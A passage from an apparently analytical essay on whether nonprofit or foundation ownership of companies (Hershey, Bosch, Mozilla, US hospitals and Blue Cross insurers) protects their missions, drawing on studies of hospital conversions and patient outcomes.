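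The company stayed independent and, at least for the time being, in the town, but possibly at the children's expense. The legal scholars Robert Sitkoff and Jonathan Klick found in a 2008 study that news of the possible sale raised Hershey's share price by more than 25% beyond what the wider market would explain. The price fell by nearly 12% when the trustees abandoned the sale. They concluded that the attorney general's intervention had cost the school hundreds of millions of dollars.

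Hansmann and Thomsen reply that this was one event at one company, and that Hershey's shares did much better than its industry and the wider American market in the four years around it, as they had for decades. That is a good answer to the claim that the trust made Hershey a badly run company. It is less helpful on whether the school would have been richer if it had taken Wrigley's money and invested it broadly, which nobody can know for certain.

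The Hershey case makes it harder to treat continued control as success. The trust's purpose was to educate children, and its trustees had a reasonable argument that selling the company would serve that purpose better. The trust still controls the company, but it kept control in 2002 because a court and an elected official overruled the trustees, who were responsible for the mission.

### Bosch divides the money from the votes

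Bosch, the German maker of car parts and appliances, separates ownership from control more completely than the other companies. A charity, the Robert Bosch Stiftung, owns about 94% of the capital but has no votes. It spends its dividends on health, education and other causes. A trust, the Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand, has about 93% of the votes and almost no capital. Its members include former Bosch executives.

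The arrangement protects the company from a charity that wants higher dividends, and it spares the charity's staff from having to run a manufacturer. But it also leaves the charity, which has the social purpose, with no say in how the company treats its workers. In September 2025 Bosch said it would cut about 13,000 jobs in its car-parts business, mainly in Germany, on top of cuts it had already announced. Managers blamed weak demand and said costs were about €2.5 billion a year too high. Employee representatives and the union IG Metall objected.

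The managers proposed the cuts, and the charity had no vote on them. The trust could replace the shareholders' representatives on the supervisory board, which oversees the managers, but it did not use that power to stop the plan. Bosch stood to lower its costs, while employees bore most of the loss. The charity's causes may eventually receive more money if Bosch recovers and pays it out.

Foundation ownership may not protect jobs. A company with no stock-market investors can still lose customers, and its founder's wish to preserve the business doesn't oblige anyone to preserve every job in it. By Hansmann and Thomsen's reasoning, a trust of experienced industrialists should be good at keeping Bosch profitable. The charity is independent of Bosch's managers but has no power over them.

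### The defense that a mission needs a healthy company

When foundations are criticized for behaving like ordinary owners, their supporters reasonably answer that a foundation that neglected its business would soon be unable to do its charitable work, because a bankrupt company cannot pay for research. Charters often put the business first. Hansmann and Thomsen cite as typical the charter of the Hempel Foundation, which owns a Danish paint company. It requires the foundation to secure the company's future on "a sound business and economic basis" before it supports charitable causes. At Novo Nordisk, too, the first of the foundation's four listed objectives is a stable basis for the companies' commercial and research work, followed by medical research, hospital care for diabetes and wider social purposes.

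Directors with such a charter do their legal duty when they replace a slow board or approve an unpopular restructuring. Philea (2026), an association of European foundations, argues that a foundation's role as a long-term owner can matter more to the economy than its donations. If the founder's main wish was for the company to last, the company's success is part of the mission.

This is a good defense of the Novo Nordisk Foundation, but it could justify almost anything profitable, including higher drug prices, a risky acquisition or thousands of job cuts, since each might leave more money for good works later. It becomes convincing evidence of commitment only if the foundation also refuses to do some profitable things. None of these four cases includes such a refusal. Even Hershey's trustees, who put the school ahead of keeping the company, wanted to help the school by getting more money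 for the company's shares.

The defense is even weaker at a company like OpenAI, whose mission concerns the product itself. Such a company could earn the revenue it needs by releasing an unsafe product, and giving the proceeds to charity would not undo the harm.

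## Revenue pressure where there are no outside shareholders

If a foundation bought out every other shareholder in its company, nobody would be left to demand dividends, but the company would still have to pay its staff and suppliers. This need to bring in enough money to keep going is revenue pressure, which is distinct from the pressure that comes from investors who want a return on their shares. The two are hard to tell apart at a company with outside shareholders because both encourage managers to sell more.

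Full ownership can strengthen a nonprofit parent's own temptation to put revenue above its mission. Larkfield's foundation bore only $20 million of the $80 million cost of delaying an unsafe product, but it would have borne all of it as the sole owner. Mozilla and America's nonprofit hospitals show how revenue pressure can affect organizations that have no outside shareholders.

### Mozilla and Google

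The Mozilla Foundation, a charity created in 2003 to promote an open and healthy internet, owns all of the Mozilla Corporation, which makes the Firefox web browser. Google pays the corporation to make Google the default search engine in Firefox. Mozilla (2025) said in a court brief that these payments provide about 85% of its American revenue. Its audited accounts for 2023 show $495 million in royalties, mainly from search engines, out of $653 million in total revenue.

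Orville McDonald writes in *A New Way for Advertising* that Mozilla's structure frees it from "the financial pressures public companies face". It does free Mozilla from investor pressure, but Google, which owns no shares in Mozilla, still has influence because it can decide not to renew their agreement. *State of Mozilla 2025* reports about $1.4 billion in reserves, no debt and planned spending of about $650 million in 2026. With no income, the reserves would last just over two years at that rate, which gives Mozilla time to replace lost revenue but doesn't make it independent.

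Mozilla left Google once, in 2014, when it made Yahoo the default search engine for American Firefox users. It says it did so to promote competition in search. Users complained, searched less, switched back to Google or stopped using Firefox, and Mozilla returned to Google in 2017. Mozilla probably wasn't sacrificing revenue when it agreed to the switch, since Yahoo had promised about $375 million a year, as Recode reported in 2016.

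A harder conflict arose after a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and the government asked him to ban payments for default placement. Mozilla has long campaigned for competition online, but the ban would have removed most of its income, and its finance chief called it an "existential threat". Mozilla argued that Firefox runs on the only browser engine that no big technology company owns, so losing that engine would give Apple and Google more control over web standards. It also said that independent browsers account for just 2.3% of Google's American search traffic, and asked the court to exempt them.

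In September 2025 Mehta banned exclusive deals for six years but let the payments continue. The government appealed, and in August 2026 Mozilla warned that a ban on the payments might force it out of the browser market, according to TechCentral.ie's *Mozilla says stricter antitrust measures against Google 'threaten Firefox'* (2026). The American Antitrust Institute (2026) asked the appeals court to ban the payments because the trial court had found that they shut rivals out of a substantial share of the market. The Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Urges Appeals Court to Restore Competition in Search* also calls for a ban.

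Mozilla has a strong case for an exemption, since the web would probably be less open if Apple and Google owned every major browser engine. But it later made a broader argument. MLex's *Mozilla says US court got it right against Google* (2026) quotes Mozilla as telling the appeals court that Mehta's remedies had "effectively redressed the competitive effects of Google's conduct". Those remedies also let Google keep paying Apple, which distributes far more searches than Firefox. Mozilla might sincerely believe the remedies worked, but it would have had great difficulty saying they hadn't.

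### Advertising in a privacy browser

Mozilla has tried to depend less on Google by selling more advertising, which conflicts with its commitment to privacy. In 2024 it bought Anonym, an advertising technology company, and added code to Firefox to measure whether ads work. The privacy group noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority that the feature tracked people without their consent (Reuters, *Mozilla hit with privacy complaint over Firefox user tracking*, 2024). According to Mozilla's *Privacy-Preserving Attribution*, the company never activated the feature and later removed it.

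Laura Chambers, then chief executive of Mozilla Corporation, apologized in *Improving online advertising through product and infrastructure* for adding the code before explaining it. She defended the wider plan, arguing that advertising will pay for most free content for the foreseeable future, so Mozilla should help make it respect privacy. Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, appealed to the organization's manifesto, which calls for "a balance between commercial profit and public benefit". An advertising business is easier to reconcile with a mission that includes commercial profit than with one that mentions only privacy.

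In February 2025 Mozilla stopped promising that it would never sell users' data. Mozilla's *An update on our terms of use* (2025) attributes the change to state laws that define "sale" very broadly. It also acknowledges that Mozilla shares some data with partners to make Firefox "commercially viable", after removing identifying details or combining many users' data. The legal explanation is plausible, but a browser with no advertising partners would have had less reason to change the promise.

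Mozilla was also slow to end an embarrassing partnership with Onerep, whose service for removing people's details from people-search websites it offered. In March 2024 the journalist Brian Krebs revealed that Onerep's founder had created dozens of such websites and still ran at least one. Mozilla said that month that it was winding down the partnership, but it was still promoting Onerep in November 2025, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Mozilla Says It's Finally Done With Two-Faced Onerep* (2025). It then announced that the partnership would end in December.

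There is also evidence that Mozilla turns down revenue for the sake of its mission. Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, who became Mozilla Corporation's chief executive in December 2025, told The Verge that blocking ad blockers in Firefox could bring in another $150 million, but that he didn't want to because it felt off-mission. The blog post *New Mozilla CEO* quotes the interview and a critic who took the remark as a hint that Mozilla had considered the idea. The $150 million is more than a fifth of Firefox-related income in 2024, which was $658.5 million. If the estimate is right, this is the kind of costly refusal that was missing from the cases of Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg, Hershey and Bosch. But it may be too high, because many people choose Firefox for its ad blockers and might leave without them. Mozilla also told the court that its privacy commitments limit what it can earn from advertising.

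### Cuts at the foundation

In November 2024 the Mozilla Foundation cut 30% of its staff and closed its separate advocacy division. Its executive director, Nabiha Syed, told staff in an email quoted by DIGIT that "Lofty goals demand hard choices". A spokesperson said the foundation was ending some of its work to become more focused, and later added that advocacy was still "a central tenet" of what it did, according to Silicon Republic's *Mozilla Foundation lays off 30pc of staff in division restructure* (2024). The Mozilla Corporation had announced about 60 layoffs that February, mostly in product development (Engadget, 2024).

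The foundation itself spent $41.2 million in 2024 and took in $37.2 million, according to tax data from ProPublica. It had $117.5 million in net assets, enough to cover the $4 million deficit for years, and Mozilla as a whole had far more. The cuts therefore reflected priorities rather than a threat to survival. Mozilla planned to spend about 80% of its 2026 budget on core products such as Firefox and the email program Thunderbird, and about 20% on AI products, investments and grants.

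Putting Firefox first is defensible because the browser is part of the mission. But Firefox also earns nearly all of Mozilla's income, so a foundation that cared only about income would make much the same choice.

### Hospitals and a payment for treating the poor

Most American community hospitals are nonprofits. They pay no income tax and usually no property tax. Plummer, Socal and Bai (2024) valued these benefits at about $37 billion for 2021. Many of these hospitals compete with for-profit hospitals for the same patients and bill the same insurers, so they allow a much better comparison between nonprofits and for-profits than Mozilla does.

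In *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending*, Mark Duggan (2000) studied what happened after California began giving large extra sums to hospitals that treated many poor patients in the early 1990s. Before then, private hospitals had left many of these patients to public hospitals. If nonprofit hospitals cared more about the poor than about money, they should have behaved differently from for-profit ones, for example by treating more poor patients before the change or by spending the new money on them afterwards.

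Private nonprofit and for-profit hospitals responded almost identically. Both attracted poor patients covered by Medicaid, the public insurance program, because those patients had become profitable, and left the less profitable uninsured to public hospitals. Nonprofits mostly added the extra revenue to their financial assets, and Duggan found no improvement in the health of the poor. Public hospitals responded less because local governments cut their own subsidies when the state money arrived.

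This is strong evidence because a change in state policy altered the incentive for all the hospitals at once. A nonprofit can hardly be blamed for accepting patients the state wanted it to accept. Saving the money is harder to defend, since the nonprofits had no shareholders to pay and could have spent it on care. Some may have wanted a reserve in case the program ended.

More recent national figures show a similar pattern. *Nonprofit Hospitals: Profits and Cash Reserves Grow, Charity Care Does Not* (Jenkins and Ho, 2023) found that nonprofit hospitals' operating profits and cash reserves rose between 2012 and 2019 without a corresponding rise in free care for patients who couldn't pay. Bai and colleagues (2021) calculated that nonprofits spent $2.30 of every $100 in expenses on such care in 2018, compared with $3.80 at for-profit hospitals and $4.10 at government ones. The comparison is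 somewhat unfair to nonprofits because for-profit hospitals are more common in states with many uninsured people.

### Services that lose money

Besides providing charity care, a hospital can give up income by keeping open a department that loses money. Jill Horwitz (2005), in *Making Profits and Providing Care*, compared more than 30 services at American urban hospitals from 1988 to 2000, adjusting for differences between the hospitals and their areas. She classified services by how profitable they usually were. Open-heart surgery was profitable, for example, and psychiatric emergency care was not.

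For-profit hospitals were the most likely to offer profitable services, government hospitals were the most likely to offer unprofitable ones, and nonprofits were often in between. For-profit hospitals also reacted faster when profitability changed. The share of for-profits offering home health care more than tripled while Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, paid generously for it, then fell after Congress cut the payments. Nonprofits changed much less. Horwitz and Nichols (2022) found that substantial differences between the three types persisted in later years.

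Whether a hospital offers a service is a crude measure, because it can keep a psychiatric emergency department open but understaff it. Still, these departments cost money every year, so the pattern is hard to explain if nonprofits care only about income.

Hansmann's theory predicts that nonprofits should also behave better where outsiders cannot easily check what they do. Hospital billing is a good test, because Medicare pays more for a complicated pneumonia than a simple one and relies largely on the hospital to say which it is. Silverman and Skinner (2004), in *Medicare Upcoding and Hospital Ownership*, tracked the share of pneumonia and similar cases that hospitals put in the best-paid category. Between 1989 and 1996, that share rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that remained nonprofit and by 23 points at those that remained for-profit. Patients probably did not become sicker at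 such different rates, so the nonprofits seem to have exploited the rules less, though they probably exploited them too.

### Prices and local monopolies

Nonprofit hospitals have sometimes argued that they can safely merge with a competitor, because a board of local people would not overcharge its own community. In 1996 a federal judge in Michigan partly relied on this argument when he allowed the two largest hospitals in Grand Rapids to merge.

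Later evidence counts against it. In 1999, Sutter, a nonprofit hospital chain, bought Summit, a nonprofit hospital in Oakland, California, near one Sutter already owned. Using insurers' claims data, Steven Tenn (2011) found that Summit's prices then rose by 28% to 44% more than those of comparable hospitals, depending on the insurer. Summit had been in financial trouble, so part of the increase may have helped keep it open.

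Higher prices could still serve the mission if the hospital spent the extra money on free care or unprofitable services. *Antitrust Treatment of Nonprofits* (Capps, Carlton and David, 2020) tested this with data from California and found no evidence that nonprofits with more market power provided more of either than for-profit hospitals did. The money may have paid for better equipment or research, but patients and their employers had no say in whether to fund them.

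### Firms by another name?

Duggan's results suggest that nonprofit hospitals behave like firms when money is at stake, and Horwitz's suggest that they differ from for-profit hospitals in whether they offer services that lose money. Both can be true, because a nonprofit can collect every available payment and charge insurers as much as possible while keeping open a psychiatric department that a for-profit hospital would close.

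A hospital's choice of services is the better test of whether its mission comes first, because it involves a real sacrifice. Nonprofit hospitals do somewhat better on this test than for-profit ones, so the ban on distributing profits, or the kind of people it attracts, seems to have some effect. But the sacrifices are limited, and nonprofits' prices are usually closer to those of for-profit hospitals than their legal purpose might suggest.

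Competition may also reduce the difference between nonprofits and for-profits. In a 2002 study of the same California program, Duggan found that nonprofits responded more strongly to the payments where more of the nearby hospitals were for-profit. Horwitz and Nichols (2009) found that nonprofits in such areas were more likely to offer profitable services and less likely to offer unprofitable ones. For-profit chains may have chosen areas where hospitals were already more commercial. But if competition is the cause, a nonprofit can come under pressure from its rivals' investors even when it has no investors of its own.

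## How charities gave up their companies: insurer and hospital conversions

Some American nonprofits that competed with for-profit companies eventually became for-profit themselves. In a conversion, a nonprofit's business becomes for-profit, usually in return for a payment to a charity. Many health insurers and hospitals have converted since the 1980s, and several of these conversions show how a nonprofit can lose its business even when no investor has the power to take it.

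The best-documented cases are Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans, health insurers that each serve a state or region and share a brand. Hospitals and doctors founded them, mostly in the 1930s. The plans originally insured anyone regardless of health, and states gave them tax breaks in return. For-profit insurers later attracted many healthy customers with lower premiums, and the plans' membership fell from 87 million in 1980 to 66 million by the mid-1990s, according to California Healthline's *Blue Cross/Blue Shield*. In 1994 the plans' national association changed its rules to let them become for-profit. Beaulieu (2003), in *Health Plan Conversions*, counted 14 that had converted.

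### The steps of a conversion

A conversion usually starts when a board decides that the nonprofit needs more capital than it can save or borrow. Since a nonprofit cannot sell shares in itself, it either moves its business into a new for-profit company or sells the business to an existing one.

The directors cannot keep the proceeds. Governing's *Stinging the Blues* explains that when a charity changes its function, American courts apply a doctrine called cy pres, Norman French for "as close as possible", which requires the charity's wealth to go to a purpose close to the original one. Someone therefore has to value the business, and a new charity, known as a conversion foundation, usually receives the money. In most states, the insurance commissioner reviews insurer conversions and the attorney general reviews hospital conversions. After approval, the foundation has money to give away, and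 shareholders choose the company's directors.

Regulators often accepted prices far too low, sometimes because they counted only tangible property and ignored the brand and customer list. An article in The American Prospect, by a Consumers Union campaigner who fought several of these deals, gives examples. The insurer PacifiCare converted in 1984 at a valuation of $360,000, and less than a year later the stock market valued it at $45 million. Executives could profit from the difference by buying shares early. At HealthNet, a California insurer, 33 executives paid $1.5 million for 20% of the company in 1992, and by April 1996 their shares were worth about $315 million.

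Suppose Larkfield's foundation is entitled to profits worth $1 billion, and a buyer offers $1.2 billion for those profits and the foundation's votes. The extra $200 million reflects what the buyer expects to earn by running Larkfield differently. Even if the price is accurate, it doesn't include what the public loses when the foundation can no longer delay an unsafe product.

### Blue Cross of California

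Blue Cross of California is the most useful of these cases because it began its conversion as a nonprofit parent controlling a company with outside shareholders. It nearly became insolvent in the late 1980s. *WellPoint Health Networks Inc*, a company history, describes how Blue Cross's chief executive, Leonard Schaeffer, cut the staff from 6,500 to 3,825 and turned a $55 million deficit in 1986 into a $159.7 million profit in 1991. Schaeffer still wanted to raise money on the stock market so that Blue Cross could compete on the same terms as its rivals.

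In 1992 Blue Cross put its most profitable operations into a new company, WellPoint Health Networks. In January 1993 it sold about 20% of WellPoint to the public for roughly $500 million. Blue Cross kept 80 million shares with ten votes each, which gave it about 98% of the votes.

Blue Cross, the parent, and WellPoint, the company, were only formally separate. Schaeffer chaired both organizations and ran WellPoint, and five of WellPoint's other eight directors were to be senior Blue Cross executives. The arrangement would still have earned a point for distance on Hansmann and Thomsen's index because, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Blue Cross Stock Sale May Raise Record $400 Million*, Schaeffer was to be the only person on both boards.

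Blue Cross called the deal a "restructuring" and argued that it was not a conversion, because the nonprofit still existed and still held most of the stock. California's Department of Corporations, which regulated this kind of insurer, accepted the argument and required no charitable payment. After talks with the department, the managers did drop a plan to give themselves stock options. By comparison, when the much smaller HealthNet openly converted in 1992, it had to give a foundation $300 million and an 80% stake.

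Consumer groups and doctors objected that Blue Cross had moved a charity's business into a for-profit company without paying for it. In 1993 state legislators negotiated donations of about $100 million. That August the state appointed a new corporations commissioner, Gary Mendoza, who thought this was far too little. In April 1994 he demanded at least $100 million that year and at least 40% of the parent's WellPoint shares for a new foundation. Blue Cross offered $125 million and a 12% stake in WellPoint. It said that no law required it to hand over stock, and that it would lose control of the company if it did.

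Blue Cross stopped defending that control a few months later. The national association had barred for-profit companies from holding the main license for the Blue Cross name, so Blue Cross had needed to stay nonprofit to keep a valuable brand. The association changed its rules in 1994 at the request of Blue Cross of California, according to Consumer Reports' *Conversions 101*. In September, Blue Cross proposed to give all its remaining assets to charity and become for-profit.

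By then $100 million was hard to defend, because WellPoint's share price was public. At just over $27 a share, the parent's 80 million shares were worth about $2.2 billion. In 1995 a competitor, Blue Shield of California, offered $4.8 billion for the whole company. WellPoint refused and agreed to merge with HealthNet's successor instead, but that deal collapsed. The final plan, in 1996, gave two foundations the parent's 80% stake plus cash, together worth more than $3 billion.

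Mendoza also fought over who would run the foundations. Blue Cross had first proposed a single foundation, run by former Blue Cross directors and free to contribute to election campaigns. Under the final terms, new, independent members held a majority on the board of the larger foundation, now the California Endowment. Former Blue Cross directors kept a majority at the smaller one, now the California HealthCare Foundation, but that foundation could not lobby.

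Blue Cross merged into WellPoint on May 20, 1996, and the nonprofit parent ceased to exist. The foundations at first owned a large part of the new company, but the plan required them to cut their share of the votes to less than 5% within five years. In the meantime, they did not have full use of their votes. Wilmington Trust's *Schedule 13G* (1996), a securities filing, shows that the bank could vote 30.4% of WellPoint's shares that June but could sell only 800 of them. The California HealthCare Foundation's *Amended and Restated Voting Trust Agreement* (1997) names the bank as trustee and the foundation as beneficiary. In 1993, by contrast, the foundation's predecessor charity had held more votes than its share of the capital would normally carry.

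WellPoint's outside investors had only 2% of the votes, so they could not have forced any of this. The parent's managers wanted a for-profit company, and the regulator wanted the public to be paid for it. Mendoza spoke as a shareholder's representative would, telling a newspaper that the public was "an 80 percent holder in WellPoint, in effect". The dispute was mostly about how much money charity should receive and who should spend it, not about whether a nonprofit should use its votes to make WellPoint a better insurer. In 2024, OpenAI proposed a similar exchange, in which its nonprofit would give up control for shares.

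The public did very well financially. The two foundations were soon giving away more than $200 million a year, whereas Mendoza had considered Blue Cross's charitable work in 1993 minimal. WellPoint also did well, and its share price tripled within a few years.

### Other states

The payment depended heavily on whether an official or a consumer group would fight for it. The table's figures come from Governing and Consumer Reports' *Some Examples of Decisions by Courts and Regulators*. The plans differed in size, so the amounts are only roughly comparable.

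| Plan | Payment | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| California | More than $3 billion | Two new foundations |
| Missouri (St. Louis) | Stock later worth about $400 million | A new foundation |
| Wisconsin | $250 million | Two medical schools |
| Virginia | $175 million | The state government |
| Georgia | $70 million to $80 million | A new foundation |
| Nevada | $1.5 million | A children's health foundation |

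Nevada's plan joined Colorado's in 1996, and nobody valued it before its assets left the state. The insurance commissioner, one of the regulators responsible, had worked for Blue Cross. When the Colorado plan later converted, Nevada had no right to a share.

Georgia passed a law in 1995 that let its plan convert without paying anything to charity, and the insurance commissioner approved distributing stock to policyholders instead. Nine consumer groups sued, and the plan settled in 1998. The St. Louis plan, like California's, had put about 80% of its business into a for-profit subsidiary with regulators' permission. When the regulators reconsidered, the plan sued them and lost.

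New Jersey's plan dropped its conversion in 1997, after the courts confirmed that the plan had charitable obligations. The timing suggests that converting was less attractive if the plan had to pay for it, though other factors may have influenced the decision.

Michael Stocker, chief executive of New York's Empire Blue Cross, called its conversion plan a "Boy Scout proposal" in which executives would receive no payments and the charity's board would not overlap with the company's, according to *BCBS for-profit* (1996). But the state legislature eventually took over the conversion and made the state the main beneficiary. Horwitz and Fremont-Smith argue in *The Common Law Power of the Legislature* that centuries of common law denied the legislature any such power, but the attorney general, the official best placed to object, defended the state rather than the charitable assets.

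### Maryland refuses CareFirst

By 2002 WellPoint was buying other Blue Cross plans, and it agreed to pay $1.3 billion for CareFirst, a nonprofit insurer in Maryland, Delaware and the District of Columbia. It later raised the price to $1.37 billion. Maryland's insurance commissioner, Steven Larsen, rejected the deal in March 2003 after taking more than 100 hours of testimony and requesting over 85,000 pages of documents.

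Maryland law prohibited a nonprofit's officers from taking any of its public assets, or from being paid because of a sale except for continuing to work for the buyer. The Maryland Insurance Administration (2003) found that the executives' original pay packages "clearly and blatantly" broke the rule on assets and that their retention bonuses broke the rule on payments. The companies had changed the terms in January 2003, but Larsen still could not conclude that the officers would receive none of the public's money.

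He also criticized the price. CareFirst had negotiated with two bidders, WellPoint and the Virginia insurer Trigon, in an auction that "seemed designed to end in a tie". CareFirst's board had given weight to getting seats on the buyer's board, and had relied on regulators to correct the price if necessary.

CareFirst's charter required it to provide insurance at "minimum cost and expense". Larsen examined the board's minutes and presentations and found no reference to that wording and no analysis of how a for-profit structure would affect customers. The board had looked for a partner that could help CareFirst dominate its region. It ruled out Highmark, a large nonprofit insurer in Pennsylvania, because Highmark had not converted. Highmark was then spending $65.6 million on what it called its social mission, mostly on subsidized insurance for people other companies avoided.

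CareFirst's chief executive, William Jews, said his company no longer did this because the government had taken over as insurer of last resort when it created Medicare and Medicaid in the 1960s, and because competition for healthy customers had forced most Blue Cross plans to stop charging everyone the same. That is a fair account of the pressure, but Larsen distinguished between running a nonprofit as efficiently as a for-profit company and adopting a for-profit company's goals. He thought CareFirst had done both. If he was right, the directors had stopped putting the nonprofit's purpose first well before they asked the state for permission to sell it, and the state noticed only because of that request.

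### Mission Health and a ten-year promise

A regulator can approve a sale and try to preserve the charity's purpose by contract. In 2018 the board of Mission Health, a nonprofit with six hospitals in western North Carolina, voted to sell them to HCA Healthcare, a for-profit hospital chain. The $1.5 billion deal closed in 2019, and the proceeds went to a new charity, the Dogwood Health Trust.

State law allowed the attorney general, Josh Stein, only a limited review. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Josh Stein Sues HCA* (2023) reports that he found the price fair and was satisfied that Dogwood would use the money for lawful charitable purposes. He also worried about patients, so he negotiated further protections. HCA agreed to keep certain services, including emergency and cancer care, until 2029. It also accepted an independent monitor and the attorney general's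 right to enforce the contract.

Stein sued in December 2023, formally on behalf of Dogwood (Jones 2023, *Attorney General Sues HCA and Mission Alleging Violations of Purchase Agreement*). He alleged that the main hospital had gone from five cancer doctors in 2021 to none, and from 44 cancer beds to 24. He said its emergency patients waited 187 minutes on average, compared with 143 nationally. HCA replied that the contract was "silent as to the quantity or quality of services required" (Jones, *HCA, Responding to Stein Lawsuit, Says it Never Committed to Quality Care*). On HCA's reading, it would break the promise only if it closed a service completely.

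In July 2026 Judge Julianna Theall Earp ruled that both readings of "shall not discontinue" were reasonable and that a trial would have to decide between them. WFDD's *Judge allows NC attorney general's lawsuit against HCA over Mission Hospital* (2026) reports that the monitor had just found two possible breaches during 2025. One concerned the end of a rehabilitation service and reduced access to others, and the other concerned a federal finding that the hospital had put patients in "immediate jeopardy", the most serious type of finding. HCA says it has complied with the contract. Inspectors have since lifted all such findings, and the state has allowed the hospital to add 95 beds.

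The ruling did not set a trial date. In October 2026, HCA began to dispute that the state had any authority to enforce the agreement, according to North Carolina Health News' *7 years after Mission deal, HCA disputes state’s authority* (2026). HCA's promises expire in 2029, so even a complete victory for the state might protect patients only briefly. It would not compensate anyone for HCA's past conduct, because the attorney general can seek only an order about future conduct, as WHQR's *Buncombe County can't be part of Stein's lawsuit against HCA* (2024) explains.

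### Price, purpose and the need for capital

Regulators who tried to get a fair price usually succeeded, at least after public pressure. They could use share prices and competing bids, and they had to get the price right only once. Managed Care's *Health Plan Foundations* put the combined assets of insurers' conversion foundations at $9 billion, across 15 states and the District of Columbia. A purpose is much harder to protect after a sale, because someone has to watch the company for years and persuade a court that vague words apply to a particular staffing decision.

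Schaeffer argued that a company and a charity should do different jobs. He told Maryland's regulators that WellPoint did not take part in programs that lost money, and that the foundations should pay for those. Beaulieu, whose research received some funding from an advocacy group in the CareFirst case, takes the idea seriously. She suggests that regulators ask how much of its mission a nonprofit still carries out, and whether a foundation could do the same work for less money. By that standard California probably made a good bargain, since Blue Cross had been doing little charitable work and the foundations did a lot. The argument works when grants can buy what the mission requires, but they can't always. Dogwood, for example, can pay for a clinic but has no say in how many nurses HCA employs.

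Boards usually gave a more urgent reason for converting, which was that the nonprofit could not survive without capital. Some of these nonprofits were certainly weak. *Governing* reports that the Blue Cross plans as a whole had a profit margin of 0.8% in 1999, compared with 2.5% for the publicly traded ones, and that the Colorado plan was struggling when it looked for a buyer. Selling such an insurer while it is still worth something may do more for its charitable purpose than letting it fail.

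The claim was less convincing elsewhere. Blue Cross of California had recovered by cutting staff and selling assets before it sold any shares to the public. Maryland's financial adviser concluded that CareFirst could pay for its own investments, and much of the capital it wanted was for buying other insurers. In Pennsylvania, several nonprofit Blue Cross plans had built up such large reserves that the state held hearings on whether they were excessive. A real need for capital also doesn't determine who should hold the votes. WellPoint raised about $500 million from investors in 1993 while its nonprofit parent kept 98% of the votes.

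## What changed for patients and policyholders after conversion

If hospitals and insurers treated patients and policyholders much the same after converting as before, nonprofit control had probably offered little protection. Either nonprofit status never made much difference, or the nonprofit had already adopted a for-profit company's goals, as Maryland's commissioner thought CareFirst had.

Most of the evidence concerns hospitals. Cutler and Jill Horwitz count 330 conversions among about 5,000 nonprofit hospitals between 1970 and 1995. Comparing the same hospital before and after conversion is more informative than comparing nonprofit hospitals with for-profit ones, because for-profit hospitals may choose richer areas where more people have insurance.

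The main difficulty in measuring the effects of conversion is that struggling hospitals convert more often. *Hospital Ownership Conversions* (Sloan, 2002) describes case studies of 16 hospitals that changed ownership, 15 of which reported or expected financial trouble. Even without a change of ownership, care at such a hospital might have worsened, or the hospital might have closed. The results therefore depend heavily on which hospitals researchers use for comparison.

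### More deaths in the first two years

In *Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?*, Picone, Chou and Sloan (2002) followed older patients admitted to 3,645 hospitals between 1984 and 1995. Of these hospitals, 133 changed from government or nonprofit to for-profit ownership. They compared each converted hospital with its own record at least five years before conversion, adjusted for patients' ages, diagnoses and disabilities, and used the other hospitals to account for national and regional trends.

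Before a hospital converted, about 25% of patients died within a year of admission. The death rate was 9 percentage points higher for patients admitted one to two years after conversion, but the difference had disappeared for those admitted three or more years after. When the researchers instead compared hospitals within the same area, the early increase was 12 points, and 5 points remained after three years.

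Staffing may explain this. Staff numbers were lowest one to two years after conversion and then partly recovered. Total pay fell much more sharply than staff numbers in the year of conversion, which suggests that the hospitals lost skilled staff in particular. Their operating margin, which is profit as a share of revenue, was eventually 6 percentage points higher than before. Picone and colleagues suggest that new managers cut too much, saw the results and reversed some of the cuts. Deaths did not rise at the 81 hospitals that moved from for-profit to government or nonprofit ownership, which suggests that the disruption of changing owners does not by itself explain the rise at hospitals that became for-profit.

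The true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 17 points, because the sample included only about 200 admissions to converted hospitals in the critical one to two years. The rise in deaths within 30 days or six months of admission was too small to rule out chance in the main comparison.

Sloan's separate study used about 419,000 hospital stays between 1988 and 1996 by patients over 65 with one of five serious conditions. After adjusting for other differences, he found no change in hospital deaths following conversion. But among patients admitted for something other than pneumonia, the share who developed pneumonia as a complication rose from 3.8% to 5.0% after conversion, while the share at hospitals that did not convert stayed at 4.2%.

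The two findings on deaths can both be true because Sloan's data ended when patients left the hospital. The average stay at converted hospitals fell from 8.5 to 7.0 days, somewhat more than elsewhere, and the share of patients transferred to other hospitals rose by about 4 percentage points. So some patients who would once have died in a converted hospital may have died somewhere else.

### No increase in the 2000s

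Joynt, Orav and Jha published a much larger study in the medical journal JAMA in 2014. It covered 237 hospitals that converted between 2003 and 2007, according to AJMC's *Financial, Clinical Outcomes for Hospitals Converting to For-Profit Status* (2014). It compared them with 631 hospitals of similar size and teaching status in the same markets. Margins improved by 2.2% at the converting hospitals and 0.4% at the others, Healthcare Dive reports. Conversion made no measurable difference to death rates, quality scores or the share of poor and minority patients. Ashish Jha, the senior researcher, told the Harvard Gazette that a focus on for-profit or nonprofit status "is a distraction" for anyone trying to improve hospital care.

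This study included 1.8 million Medicare patients at the converting hospitals, so it would almost certainly have detected a 9-point rise in deaths. But hospitals were under more public scrutiny than in the 1990s, because the government's Hospital Compare program was publishing quality measures and groups such as Leapfrog were campaigning for safer hospitals. The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?* quotes the researchers' view that older findings might no longer hold for this reason. If public scrutiny made harmful cuts harder to hide, both studies could be right. The earlier result could also have been partly chance.

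Jha's conclusion is also broader than the evidence. The researchers had no reliable measure of charity care and could not rule out a decrease. Medicare data also provide little information about patients without insurance.

### Care for people who cannot pay

*A Statistical Analysis of the Impact of Nonprofit Hospital Conversions* (Hadley, Gray and Collins, 2001) accounts for struggling hospitals by comparing similar hospitals. It uses a statistical model of which private nonprofit hospitals were likely to convert, and compares 105 that converted between 1985 and 1994 with 278 that seemed likely to but did not.

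Between 1993 and 1996, Medicaid admissions, emergency visits and births changed by similar amounts at converted hospitals and the others. The number of Medicaid patients grew more slowly at converted hospitals in the five years after conversion, but it had also grown more slowly there in the three years before, so conversion probably wasn't the cause. There was also no sign that conversion kept hospitals open, since about 16% of the converted ones had closed by 1996, compared with 13% of the others.

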